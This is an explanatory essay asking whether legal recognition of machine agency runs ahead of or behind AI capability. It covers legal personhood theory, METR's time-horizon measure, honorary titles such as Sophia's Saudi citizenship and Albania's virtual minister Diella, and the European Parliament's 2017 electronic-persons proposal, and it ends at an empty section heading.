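# Does legal recognition of machine agency run ahead of AI capability or behind it?

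## What legal recognition is and how to compare it with capability

Legal recognition of machine agency covers any rule, ruling or official act that gives a machine, or something a machine does, a standing in law. It ranges from titles that bring no enforceable rights or duties to legal personhood, the status of an entity that can hold rights and duties of its own. Requests for such recognition are older than today's AI. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking humanoid robot. That year the European Parliament also suggested a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. In 2019 patent offices were deciding whether an AI system called DABUS could count as an inventor. Some US states have since passed statutes that bar AI systems from personhood in advance.

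Machines changed a great deal over the same years, and people complain both that the law has run ahead of what machines can do and that it has failed to keep up. Because of what a legal person is, legal status and ability often do not belong on one scale, but both complaints assume that they do.

### Persons without abilities

A legal person is any entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties of its own. Natural persons are human beings, who hold the status from birth. Juristic persons are non-human legal persons that the law creates, such as companies and states. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), also divides human beings into active and passive legal persons. Adults of sound mind are active, because they run their own affairs and are responsible for what they do. Infants are passive, because someone else administers their rights and nobody holds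 them responsible.

A newborn is a legal person despite being able to do almost nothing. Conversely, enslaved adults and, under English common law, married women had the same abilities as other adults but lacked much of their legal status. Kurki notes that even enslaved people had some legal status. Roman slaves could own property with their master's permission, and enslaved people in the United States could stand trial and appeal their convictions.

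The gap between status and ability is even wider for juristic persons. In 1819 the US Supreme Court described the corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible". A company can own a building on the day it is registered, although it has no body, beliefs or skills. Chesterman (2020) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* that most juristic persons are at least groups of people, but temples in India, the entire ecosystem of Ecuador and a river in New Zealand are exceptions.

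New Zealand's Whanganui River became a legal person in 2017 after more than a century of struggle. The law recognises it as a living, indivisible whole and as an ancestor of the local Māori people. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) stress that the law includes no claim that the river is conscious. On their reading, New Zealand chose personhood because it improved the river's governance where two legal traditions met.

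Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* that the legal person in such cases is an organisation, tied to a group of human beings, with rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the river itself. A legislature could abolish that legal person by statute, but not the river. Maritime law lets a court arrest a ship, hear a claim against it and sell it to pay the judgment when the owner is out of reach. Leibo and colleagues take this as a precedent for treating an AI agent as a defendant. Alexander and colleagues answer that the procedure only lets a court bind absent owners and gives the ship no standing.

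They seem to be right about ships. The disagreement about rivers matters less for a comparison with capability, because the river contributes no ability on either account. But the objection does show that somebody has to act. A company signs a contract when a director signs it, and a river sues when its guardians sue. Chesterman contrasts companies, which consist of human beings and operate through them, with AI systems, which human beings make. A legislature could still make a thermostat a legal person tomorrow, with a human board to act for it. Ability starts to matter when the machine is meant to use its rights and perform its duties without a human doing the decisive part.

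### Useful persons and deserving ones

Chesterman distinguishes two reasons a state might create or acknowledge a legal person. The instrumental reason is that the status is useful, for example because it encourages investment or gives an injured party someone to sue. The inherent reason is that the entity deserves the status because of what it is. Arguments for AI personhood are usually instrumental and use the company as their model. Chesterman objects that many of them also rely, without saying so, on the inherent idea that a machine people cannot tell from a human should have the same status as a human.

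The instrumental argument depends on a liability gap, a case of harm for which no human or company can be held responsible under existing rules. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and causes damage years later. If the agent were a legal person, a court could seize its operating capital. Chesterman replies that people often overstate such gaps, and that personhood would also shift risk away from the firms and people who bear it now. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is its own legal person. The manufacturer could tell the victim to collect from the car, which owns nothing.

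For the victim, the deciding difference between these two examples is that the ownerless agent has money and the car doesn't, however capable either of them is.

Inherent reasons for granting legal personhood depend on ability, or at least on some inner quality, but courts have not accepted demonstrated ability as enough. In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, filed lawsuits on behalf of four captive chimpanzees, arguing that the animals showed advanced cognition, autonomy and self-awareness. A New York appeals court did not dispute this, but ruled against the chimpanzees because they could not bear legal duties. Chesterman finds that reason curious, since infants and people in a coma cannot bear duties either. In a parallel case the court answered that infants and comatose people are still human beings, which is circular. The chimpanzee cases are evidence against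 expecting AI systems to win personhood through performance alone.

Chesterman argued in 2026 that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. Other writers reject the framework. Leibo and colleagues argue that personhood has no essence to discover, in humans or in anything else. They say that communities confer the status, and that we should ask which obligations it would be useful to attach to which systems. Alexander and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of human beings, arguing that human personhood rests on facts about human nature that the law recognises but does not create.

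This dispute affects what it means for the law to be late. If a legal status rests on a fact about an entity, the law can be late in a strong sense, as it was with slavery, because the fact was there all along. If a status is only a tool, lateness means that a practical problem has gone unsolved for longer than necessary.

### A bundle that comes apart

Whether an entity is a legal person is a yes-or-no matter, as Chesterman puts it, but the rights and duties that come with the status lie on a spectrum. A company can typically own property, borrow, make contracts, sue, be sued and be convicted of crimes. Even in the United States, which has arguably given companies more constitutional protection than any other country, a company has no right against self-incrimination. Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights but no duties.

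Kurki calls his account of personhood the Bundle Theory. Leibo and colleagues also treat personhood as a bundle, but they emphasize more how freely a society can rearrange it. They compare it to property, since someone who is entitled to use land is not always entitled to sell it. Similarly, a state could expose an AI agent to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it make contracts without deciding that it is conscious.

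The parts of the bundle presuppose very different things once no human is there to help:

| Part of the bundle | Who has it without being able to use it alone | What a machine would need in order to use it alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owning property | An infant, a company | Skill in managing assets |
| Making contracts | A company, through its staff | Judgment about terms, and the means to perform them |
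| Suing | A river, through its guardians | Noticing a wrong and running a case |
| Being sued | A company | Assets, and some way to answer the claim |
| Voting | Hardly anyone; states largely reserve it for adult citizens | Political judgment and membership of the community |
| Protection from harm | An animal | No skill; perhaps a capacity to suffer |

Protection does not require personhood. Animals are property in most respects, yet, as Chesterman points out, it is a crime to torture a chimpanzee but not a computer. Other parts of the bundle of rights and duties depend on each other. A machine with duties but no property could not pay damages. A central fund could pay on its behalf, but that would amount to compulsory insurance and make the machine's legal personality a formality.

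The Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, has also taken up the idea of separate bundles. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission noted in a discussion paper that different categories of legal person can have different rights and obligations. It also said it was "not clear presently" that any AI system was "sufficiently advanced" for legal personality. These remarks are in some tension, because different bundles require different abilities, and a system advanced enough to make a contract may be nowhere near advanced enough to vote.

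### Four questions to ask of each case

Comparing a legal status with a machine's ability therefore takes more than two dates. It takes answers to four questions:

1. What changed in law? A press release, a parliamentary resolution, a court ruling and a statute can all make the same headline, and only some of them alter anyone's rights.
2. What ability does the status presuppose? Sometimes the legal text names it. In other cases it has to come from the reasons that supporters gave, and for some statuses there is none.
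3. What could the system do at that date, without a human doing the decisive part?
4. Who gained? Chesterman expects that the likelier beneficiaries of AI personality would be the producers and users of the systems, whom it would shield from some or all liability.

The law is ahead of capability when it grants a status to a system that lacks the ability the status presupposes, and behind when it withholds the status from a system that has that ability. If a status presupposes no ability, neither word applies, and knowing who gained from it usually explains more.

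Chesterman describes Sophia as essentially a chatbot with a face. Citizenship that included a real vote would have been far ahead of its capability, but a ceremonial title presupposes no capability and so could not be ahead of it, however odd it looked. High-frequency trading shows why ranking machines by general capability would mislead. Trading programs conclude agreements with one another on behalf of the firms that run them, and courts can uphold those agreements without treating the programs as persons. These narrow programs could not hold a conversation, but they can do what this form of recognition presupposes, which is to place and accept orders within set limits.

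Alexander and colleagues report that the law treats AI systems as objects, not as subjects with rights and duties, wherever it has ruled on the matter. This would show that the law is behind AI capability only for the rights and duties that presuppose abilities AI systems now have.

### A rough measure of general capability

Answering the question about a particular system requires examining that system, but it helps to know the general level of AI capability. In 2017 AI systems were narrow. One program could play Go and another could label photographs, but none could handle arbitrary office tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides a rough common measure for the years since 2019.

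METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length; for the rest it relies on estimates or on times from quality tests. The AI agent then makes six independent runs at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

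P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)),

where t is the human time and a and b are the two fitted numbers. The chance of success is one half where b log t equals a, so the horizon is e^(a/b).

On this measure GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of a few seconds at most. The best models reached about an hour in March 2025. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) described the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

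The individual figures are also uncertain. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Despite these problems, the broad trend holds, with horizons rising from seconds in 2019 to about an hour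 in early 2025 and several hours or more by 2026.

Those hours also apply mainly to software tasks. METR reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Models also lag in judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A legal status that presupposes good judgment about people or policy therefore needs separate evidence of that judgment.

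### What a time horizon leaves open

A long horizon also does not show that a machine can carry responsibility. By definition, the model is expected to fail at half of the tasks of that length, and METR warns that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR's tasks are also self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a human, whereas most legal duties are owed between parties who deal with each other. Even perfect reliability would not show that sanctions work on a machine. Chesterman argues that a fine would deter an AI system only if it were programmed to pursue economic gain.

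Ownership is even less related to anything METR measures. An infant heir can own an estate without being able to run it, while the manager hired to run it owns none of it. Under property law, a model that can do several hours of skilled work is at best in the manager's position.

The tasks score what a system produces and don't measure consciousness. Chesterman makes the same point about Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in written conversation. The game tested whether a machine could deceive, without considering whether it was aware. A chimpanzee would score zero on METR's software tasks. Yet Judge Fahey of New York's highest court, concurring in the decision not to hear the chimpanzees' appeal, wrote of a chimpanzee that "there is no doubt that it is not merely a thing."

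## Robot citizenship and other honorary titles for machines

Governments and companies have given machines titles that normally belong to people, such as citizen, resident, director and minister. These honorary titles carry no enforceable rights or duties, although their sponsors seldom said so when announcing them. The best-known examples range from a robot seal in 2010 to a virtual minister in 2025, and each sponsor had something to promote.

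### Sophia in Riyadh

Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company, first switched on the robot Sophia in 2016. On 25 October 2017, Sophia appeared in Riyadh at the Future Investment Initiative, a conference where Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund seeks foreign investors. The American journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed the robot on stage, in a conversation that DW's *Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship* described as stilted. During the interview, Sorkin announced to Sophia, "you have been awarded the first Saudi citizenship for a robot." The robot thanked the kingdom and said it was very honoured.

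A panel moderator announced Sophia's citizenship, and government publicists officially confirmed it. CGTN's *In a first, Sophia the humanoid robot gets Saudi citizenship* (2017) reproduced a tweet from the Center for International Communication, the foreign press office of the Saudi information ministry. A press release followed, and the copy in elEconomista's *Saudi Arabia First Country to Grant a Robot Citizenship* (2017) credits its photograph to the same office. The interior ministry, which handles naturalisation applications, had no visible part in the process. Dezeen (2017), a design magazine, noted that nobody at the event had discussed the details, and that it was unclear whether the robot would have a human citizen's rights or the kingdom would devise a separate system for robots. No such system followed, and no decree, register entry or passport has come to light.

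Human applicants for Saudi citizenship face a more demanding procedure than Sophia did. Under the citizenship law of 1954, as later amended, a foreign adult normally needs ten years of legal residence, spoken and written Arabic, a lawful income and a clean criminal record. Sophia was less than two years old, so it could not have met the residence requirement. It conversed in English and was in Riyadh for a conference. The child of a Saudi mother and a foreign father is not automatically a citizen and generally has to apply on reaching adulthood.

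RoboticsTomorrow's *Saudi Arabia First Country to Grant a Robot Citizenship* (2017), a reprint of the press release, ties the announcement to the investment summit and to Vision 2030, the government's plan for the country's future. The kingdom gained publicity for both. It also used the summit to promote a planned $500 billion city in the desert, and a robot citizen suited that pitch. Hanson Robotics gained a world-famous product. In November 2017 the United Nations Development Programme gave the robot another title, "Innovation Champion".

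No one has identified a right or duty that Sophia acquired with citizenship. Hanson Robotics continued to own the robot, ship it to events and switch it off, which no state would let a company do to a human citizen. The Saudi patent office later refused to recognize an AI system as an inventor.

### How Sophia worked

Three weeks after the Riyadh event, Dave Gershgorn's Quartz article *Inside the Mechanical Brain of the World's First Robot Citizen* described how the robot worked. Hanson Robotics ran it in different configurations for different occasions. For speeches, staff loaded a text in advance and matched facial expressions to it. For conversation, software transcribed what a person said and chose a pre-written reply that seemed to fit, sometimes filling in a fact from the internet, such as the price of a cryptocurrency. The company used another configuration for research into more general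 AI. Cameras and face-tracking software let the robot turn towards people and meet their eyes, and motors under the rubber skin moved its face.

Experts who looked at the code told Gershgorn that Sophia was best understood as a chatbot with a face. Its maker, Hanson Robotics, has described it similarly, as partly a science fiction character made by humans and partly real science, and has acknowledged that the robot's words sometimes come from people rather than its software. Ben Goertzel, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge in November 2017 that Sophia did not have human-level intelligence. He still defended the show, arguing that a smiling robot face gives an audience a sense of what may be coming, while a description of probabilistic logic teaches them nothing.

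Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, was much harsher. In January 2018 he wrote that Sophia was to AI "as prestidigitation is to real magic", and suggested the name "Potemkin AI". He objected to the deception. Chatbots that choose from stored replies were ordinary technology in 2017 and there was nothing wrong with building one, but people who saw a robot accept citizenship had no way to tell whether it was thinking or choosing a stored reply.

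The acceptance speech in Riyadh was probably a stored reply, or something close to it. Sorkin presented the news as if it had just come in, yet the robot answered at once with a polished statement about being the first of its kind, and the press release carried nearly the same words. A system that selects from prepared text could give that answer only if somebody had written it beforehand.

The occasion did require a convincing face. Live Science's *Lifelike 'Sophia' Robot Granted Citizenship to Saudi Arabia* (2017) emphasized Sophia's mobile, expressive features, the area in which Hanson Robotics really was advanced. People readily treat human-like machines as agents, and the sponsors of honorary titles rely on this tendency.

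### A resident of Tokyo and a seal in the family register

Ten days after the Riyadh conference, Shibuya Ward in central Tokyo made a chatbot named Shibuya Mirai an official resident. It has no body, plays a chatty seven-year-old boy, and exchanges text messages with people on LINE, Japan's main messaging app (*AI 'boy' granted residency in central Tokyo*, 2017). The ward issued the chatbot a special residence certificate and said it hoped to make local government more familiar to residents so that officials would hear more of their opinions.

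Microsoft, which built the bot Mirai with the ward, says in *AI in Japan* that the ward granted it residency as a reward for serving the area's 224,000 people so well. The ward's own explanation is more plausible: it wanted a mascot, and it used the bot as one. According to Dentsu-ho's *"AI Character Chatbot" Becomes a Shibuya Resident!*, Mirai later held voice conversations with the mayor and with comedians at Shibuya's New Year's Eve countdown.

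A special certificate is an official memento. Ordinary resident registration in Japan is the basis for the electoral roll, national health insurance and a child's place at school, and Mirai received none of these. Other Japanese municipalities had already issued special certificates to cartoon characters, including Astro Boy in Niiza in 2003 and the robot cat Doraemon in Kawasaki in 2012. Since cartoon characters can receive one, the certificate requires no ability, and a chatbot that could hold a simple conversation could already do more than was required.

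The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson (2014) reports in *Human Rights vs. Robot Rights* that in November 2010 the mayor of Nanto, a small city in Toyama prefecture, granted a *koseki* to Paro, a robot in the form of a baby harp seal. Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata, was entered as its father. A *koseki* is the family register in which Japan records its nationals' births, marriages, adoptions and deaths. People use it to prove their nationality and inheritance claims, and foreigners cannot have one of their own. A child in Shibata's register would be his heir, but nobody has suggested that Paro is, so the document had the form of a family register without its legal effects.

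Paro's abilities are modest and well suited to its job of comforting people in nursing homes. It recognises names and answers with seal-like sounds when someone strokes or speaks to it, according to Web Japan's *Cuddly Robot Comforts the Elderly*. The slides of a talk by Shibata (2016) list touch sensors across the whole surface of the body and a test in which the fur withstood 100,000 strokes. After covering the engineering and the factory, the slides show pictures of the local mountains, a World Heritage site and a 1,200-year-old papermaking craft, which may explain why Nanto cared about the robot. Paro is made in Nanto, and its register entry advertised the city and the robot together.

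### The algorithm on the board

In May 2014 the BBC and other outlets reported that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm investing in treatments for diseases of ageing, had appointed an algorithm to its board of directors. The program, VITAL, estimated which life science companies were likely to succeed by analysing data such as their funding, patents and clinical trials. The firm said that VITAL would have a vote on investments, as the other board members did.

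VITAL could not have been a director, because Hong Kong's Companies Ordinance allows only human beings and, in some private companies, other corporate bodies to be directors. It therefore owed the company no duty of care, and no shareholder could have sued it for a bad investment. Dmitry Kaminskiy, a partner in the firm, later described it as a board member with observer status and said that the human members had agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL's analysis supported the decision.

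If the human directors kept to that agreement, VITAL had more practical influence than any other machine in this section, since a negative result could stop an investment. But that influence came from the directors' promise to each other, and they could have made the same promise about a spreadsheet. Announcing a board seat added worldwide press coverage for a small, little-known fund.

### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

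On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented his new cabinet to a meeting of his Socialist Party. One member was Diella, an AI system depicted as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. Since January, it had helped citizens obtain state documents through the government's online portal. Rama promised that it would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free", Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* reported.

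The promise that Diella would award state contracts sets it apart from the robots and mascots. Awarding contracts requires comparing bids, recognising a specification written to favour one company, and giving reasons that survive an appeal. Diella has shown none of these abilities by helping people download certificates.

Diella, Albania's promised AI minister, did not legally become a minister. President Bajram Begaj's decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for "the creation and functioning of the Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence", in the English wording given by Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). Press accounts differ on the decree's date and on which article contains the clause, but they agree that Rama bears the responsibility. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution,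 he avoided calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). Diella was not on the list of 16 cabinet members that he approved on 15 September, and DW described it as an entity with no legal existence. Albania's constitution also reserves ministerial office for people eligible to sit in parliament, which means adult citizens.

Two weeks after the announcement, the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the research group AlgorithmWatch concluded in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was not really part of the government. He described it as one of a series of failed attempts, dating back to at least 2017, to improve on human politicians with software. Romania's prime minister, for instance, introduced an AI "honorary adviser" called Ion in 2023.

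Diella's record since then is thin. In the first half of 2026 Rama tried to dispel an impression that "Diella does the work it previously did and then simply rests". His remarks, which the Albanian Government published, show that little of the procurement system existed. Experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had cleared them, and the government was ready to start building. The finished system would collect bidders' documents from more than 40 public registries, help to draft specifications and evaluate offers. Anyone who objected to a result could have the whole process reviewed by hand.

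Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj has also described AI in procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year, according to an undated Media and Information Agency notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the details of how Diella would oversee tenders were still unsettled in August 2026.

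By November, fourteen months after Rama had entrusted the virtual minister Diella with every public tender, the promise had changed. At the launch of a new model for centralised purchasing, he announced a second avatar, Gjoni, which would handle a number of procurement processes alongside Diella. He added that decisions would remain with humans, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*. Diella's part in the launch was a video message presenting the reform, according to 24 Ore's *Më pak burokraci*.

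Today's AI models might do useful parts of a procurement officer's job, such as reading long bids and flagging inconsistencies. Albania's experience doesn't show whether they can, because the government had not yet built a system to try it with. The government announced that Diella would have the power to award contracts, but the decree did not grant it. If the decree had granted that power in September 2025, the law would have been well ahead of anything Diella had demonstrated.

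Rama has still benefited from the title. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and corruption in public contracts is among the main obstacles. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) discussed the announcement alongside the jailing of Tirana's mayor, a close ally of Rama, on corruption charges, and a former deputy prime minister's flight from indictments. In another speech published by the Albanian Government, Rama called Diella "a global phenomenon". In September 2026, he presented it to the United Nations General Assembly as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

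A month before that speech, IntelliNews had summarised an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, into the state agency that developed Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some of them in cash hidden in wine boxes. The agency's director and deputy director face charges, though nobody had been indicted by August. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. But an AI system can be no more trustworthy than the people who write its specifications and control its data, and in Diella's case those people work at this agency.

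### Whether empty titles do harm

The obvious defence of all these titles is that they took nothing from anyone. Granting them to Sophia and Mirai did not deprive any Saudi of a passport or any child in Shibuya of a school place. Chesterman calls the Saudi and Tokyo gestures publicity stunts rather than revolutions in legal thought, and most lawyers would probably consider the matter no further.

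Critics of the Saudi announcement thought it devalued citizenship, a status the kingdom denied to many of its residents. CGTN opened its report by noting that a robot had become a citizen before hundreds of thousands of expatriates. Many migrant workers in the kingdom could not change employer or leave the country without their sponsor's permission. In October 2017, Saudi women still needed a male guardian's consent to travel abroad, and they would not be allowed to drive for another eight months. Saudi social media users quickly pointed out that Sophia had appeared on stage without a guardian or a headscarf.

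A similar dispute had arisen in Japan long before. In 2003 a ward in Yokohama issued a special residence certificate to Tama-chan, a wild seal that had appeared in local rivers. The law then kept foreign residents off the ordinary resident register, however long they had lived and paid taxes in Japan. Some of them put on seal costumes and whiskers and asked for certificates too. Japan opened the register to foreign residents in 2012.

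A good reply to this objection is that the injustice comes from the rules about guardians, sponsors and registers, which would have been just as unfair if nobody had honoured a robot or a seal. Cancelling Sophia's citizenship would not have let any Saudi woman travel. If anything, the titles helped the critics, because people who would have skipped an article on residence law read about the robot and the seal. The protesters in Yokohama understood this and used the seal's title against the authorities.

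The reply shows that the titles did not weaken anyone's rights, but the insult remains. A state that waives every requirement for a machine, for the sake of a conference, shows how easily it could waive some of them for people. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, raised a different objection when she spoke to The Verge at the time. She asked how people are affected by thinking they can buy a citizen, a supposed equal with an off switch. That worry would be stronger if many people had believed in Sophia's citizenship. There is better evidence of harm to public understanding of AI. Goertzel himself said that much of the public thought human-level AI had already arrived, and his company's robot had surely contributed to that belief.

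Diella is harder to defend as harmless, because its title concerned public money. "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella," one Facebook user wrote in a comment quoted by Tirana Times. The decree makes Rama legally responsible, but a minister might still escape political blame for a dubious contract by pointing to a machine presented as impartial. Rama later gave assurances that humans will decide and that losing bidders can check each step by hand. If the finished system works that way, that excuse would be much weaker.

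The title has also led to a lawsuit over a person's rights. In September 2025, the Albanian actor Anila Bisha was watching Rama present his cabinet when she saw her own face on the new minister (DW, 2026). She is suing the government for using her face and voice without permission. The government denies the claim.

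## The European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons

In February 2017, eight months before Sophia appeared in Riyadh, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study whether the most advanced robots should one day become "electronic persons". The Commission is the EU's executive and proposes almost all EU legislation. Parliament's request gave no robot any rights or duties, and no law creating such a status followed. But unlike the sponsors of honorary titles, the request's supporters wanted to solve a practical problem, which was who would pay when a robot that learns from experience harms someone in a way nobody could have foreseen.

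### From draft report to resolution

Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics in January 2015. The group held ten meetings and took advice from scientists, lawyers and other interested parties, according to Mańko's *New laws needed for robots* (2017). Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, wrote its report. Her first draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), went further than the text that Parliament later adopted:

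| Issue | Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electronic persons | A status with "specific rights and obligations" | A status "in the long run", with a duty to pay for damage and no mention of rights |
| Human responsibility | Shrinks as the robot's ability to learn grows | Grows, for whoever trains the robot, as its ability to learn grows |
| Compensation fund | Could also take in investments, donations and payments for the robot's work | No mention of a robot's earnings |
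| Basis of liability | Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault | The Commission chooses between strict liability and liability for whoever could best manage the risk |

The most important change concerned human responsibility. Under the draft, a manufacturer's liability would have fallen as its robot's ability to learn increased. Members reversed this and added that "at the present stage the responsibility must lie with a human". They edited the passage on the fund more hastily. It still states that a fund should "not only" guarantee compensation, but they deleted the second half of the sentence, which was about the robot's income.

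Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017. EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) gives the vote as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, while Parliament's own summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives it as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. Despite the large majority, Delvaux was unhappy because a centre-right coalition had removed her warnings about jobs. Her draft had asked member states to consider a general basic income.

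The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) lists electronic personhood as the last of six options in paragraph 59. Parliament called on the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions" when it assessed the impact of a future law. The sixth option was to create a separate legal status for robots "in the long run". Under it, the most advanced autonomous robots, if no others, would have "the status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Even more tentatively, Parliament added "possibly applying electronic personality to cases where robots make autonomous decisions" or deal independently with third parties.

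The Commission could refuse the request as long as it gave reasons. Mańko, writing for Parliament's research service, summarised the resolution for the public without mentioning electronic persons. Most headlines about the draft report, by contrast, were about personhood. Robohub regretted this in *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) because it found much else to recommend in the report, above all a code of ethics for robot designers.

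### The harm nobody could foresee

The case for a new status rested on a liability gap. To win an ordinary negligence claim, a victim must show that someone could have foreseen the harm and avoided it. The EU's 1985 product liability directive removed that requirement, but victims still had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between the two. Parliament feared that robots that keep learning after they are sold would defeat both kinds of claim.

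A delivery robot might learn over months on quiet pavements that people step aside for it, and then knock down a blind pedestrian. Members of the Parliament concluded that traditional liability rules would not identify anyone who had to pay if the programmer hadn't written that rule, the owner hadn't taught it, and the robot had no defect when it left the factory.

That conclusion follows for negligence, but strict liability doesn't depend on foresight. Members conceded in the same resolution that makers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot did. When Gizmodo asked Kate Darling, a researcher in robot ethics, about the proposal, she said that a cat makes autonomous decisions too, but nobody holds the cat legally responsible. French law has long made an animal's owner or keeper liable for the damage it does, even if it has escaped.

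Parliament also read the 1985 directive too narrowly when it wrote that the directive could cover only a robot's manufacturing defects. The directive treated a product as defective if it lacked the safety that people were entitled to expect, and a design that lets a robot learn dangerous behaviour could well fail that test. It was doubtful whether software counted as a product, but the main weaknesses were the producer's defences. A producer escaped liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the sale or, in most member states, that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. Those defences fit a learning robot rather well, so there was a gap, though a narrower one than Parliament described. Legislators could close it by rewriting the defences.

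Most of the measures in paragraph 59 would have worked without electronic persons. Producers or owners would buy compulsory insurance, as motorists do, but the policy would have to cover everyone in the chain from programmer to user. A compensation fund would pay where no insurance did. Each robot would carry a registration number, and anyone dealing with it could look up which fund covered it, who had paid in, and the limits of the fund's liability for damage to property. Makers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to the fund, or jointly took out insurance, could receive limited liability in return. Members left open whether to have a single fund or one for each category of robot, and whether contributors should pay once or throughout the robot's life.

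Electronic personality would have given victims another party to sue. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian member who voted for the report, said in the European Parliament (2017) that the status could make it easier to compensate victims when no human was fully responsible.

### The robots of 2016 and 2017

The proposal for electronic persons assumed a robot that could act alone. Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". Its criteria for a "smart robot" were much less demanding: the robot had to gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, have at least a minor physical support, and not be alive. Learning from experience was optional, although the argument for a liability gap depended on it. A robot vacuum cleaner would have met the required criteria. Parliament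 never defined which smart robots were "the most sophisticated".

RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), from a research group at Utrecht University, raised a similar doubt about the definition of autonomy. Read loosely, the definition would count even the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation in which cells switch on and off by fixed rules, as taking decisions. No robot would meet a strict reading, because being built by somebody is itself an external influence.

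Parliament considered driverless cars the machines most in need of new rules. Companies testing them in California had to report every "disengagement", when the human at the wheel took over because the technology failed or safety required it. Google's project, which became Waymo at the end of 2016, reported 124 disengagements that year in 635,868 miles, or about one every 5,100 miles. Bosch reported 1,442 in 983 miles. Companies chose their own roads and judged for themselves which takeovers to count, so the figures don't rank them reliably, but they show that even the best system needed a trained human in reserve. In November 2017, nine months after the vote, Waymo announced that it had begun running some cars in a suburb of Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat.

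Robots that handled objects were further behind. At Amazon's picking competition in the summer of 2016, robots had to take assorted goods from warehouse shelves. The winner, from Delft in the Netherlands, picked about 100 items an hour, compared with roughly 400 for a human worker, and failed on about one attempt in six.

These machines also did little of the learning that worried Parliament. Engineers improved a test car's software by retraining it on data from the whole fleet, then checked the new version and installed it. The car did not learn on its own while driving. When a car behaved unexpectedly, it was easy to identify the company that had chosen to put that version on the road.

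Parliament acknowledged that many robotic applications were "still in an experimental phase", and it changed Delvaux's "independent decisions" to "quasi-independent decisions" when describing what robots could already do. Creating electronic persons in 2017 would have put the law well ahead of capability, but Parliament asked only for a study of a distant option. Its definition has held up less well than its timing. By 2026 the most capable AI agents were programs without bodies. Parliament's criteria would have excluded them, unless a server counts as physical support, but would have included a robot lawnmower.

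### The experts' letter

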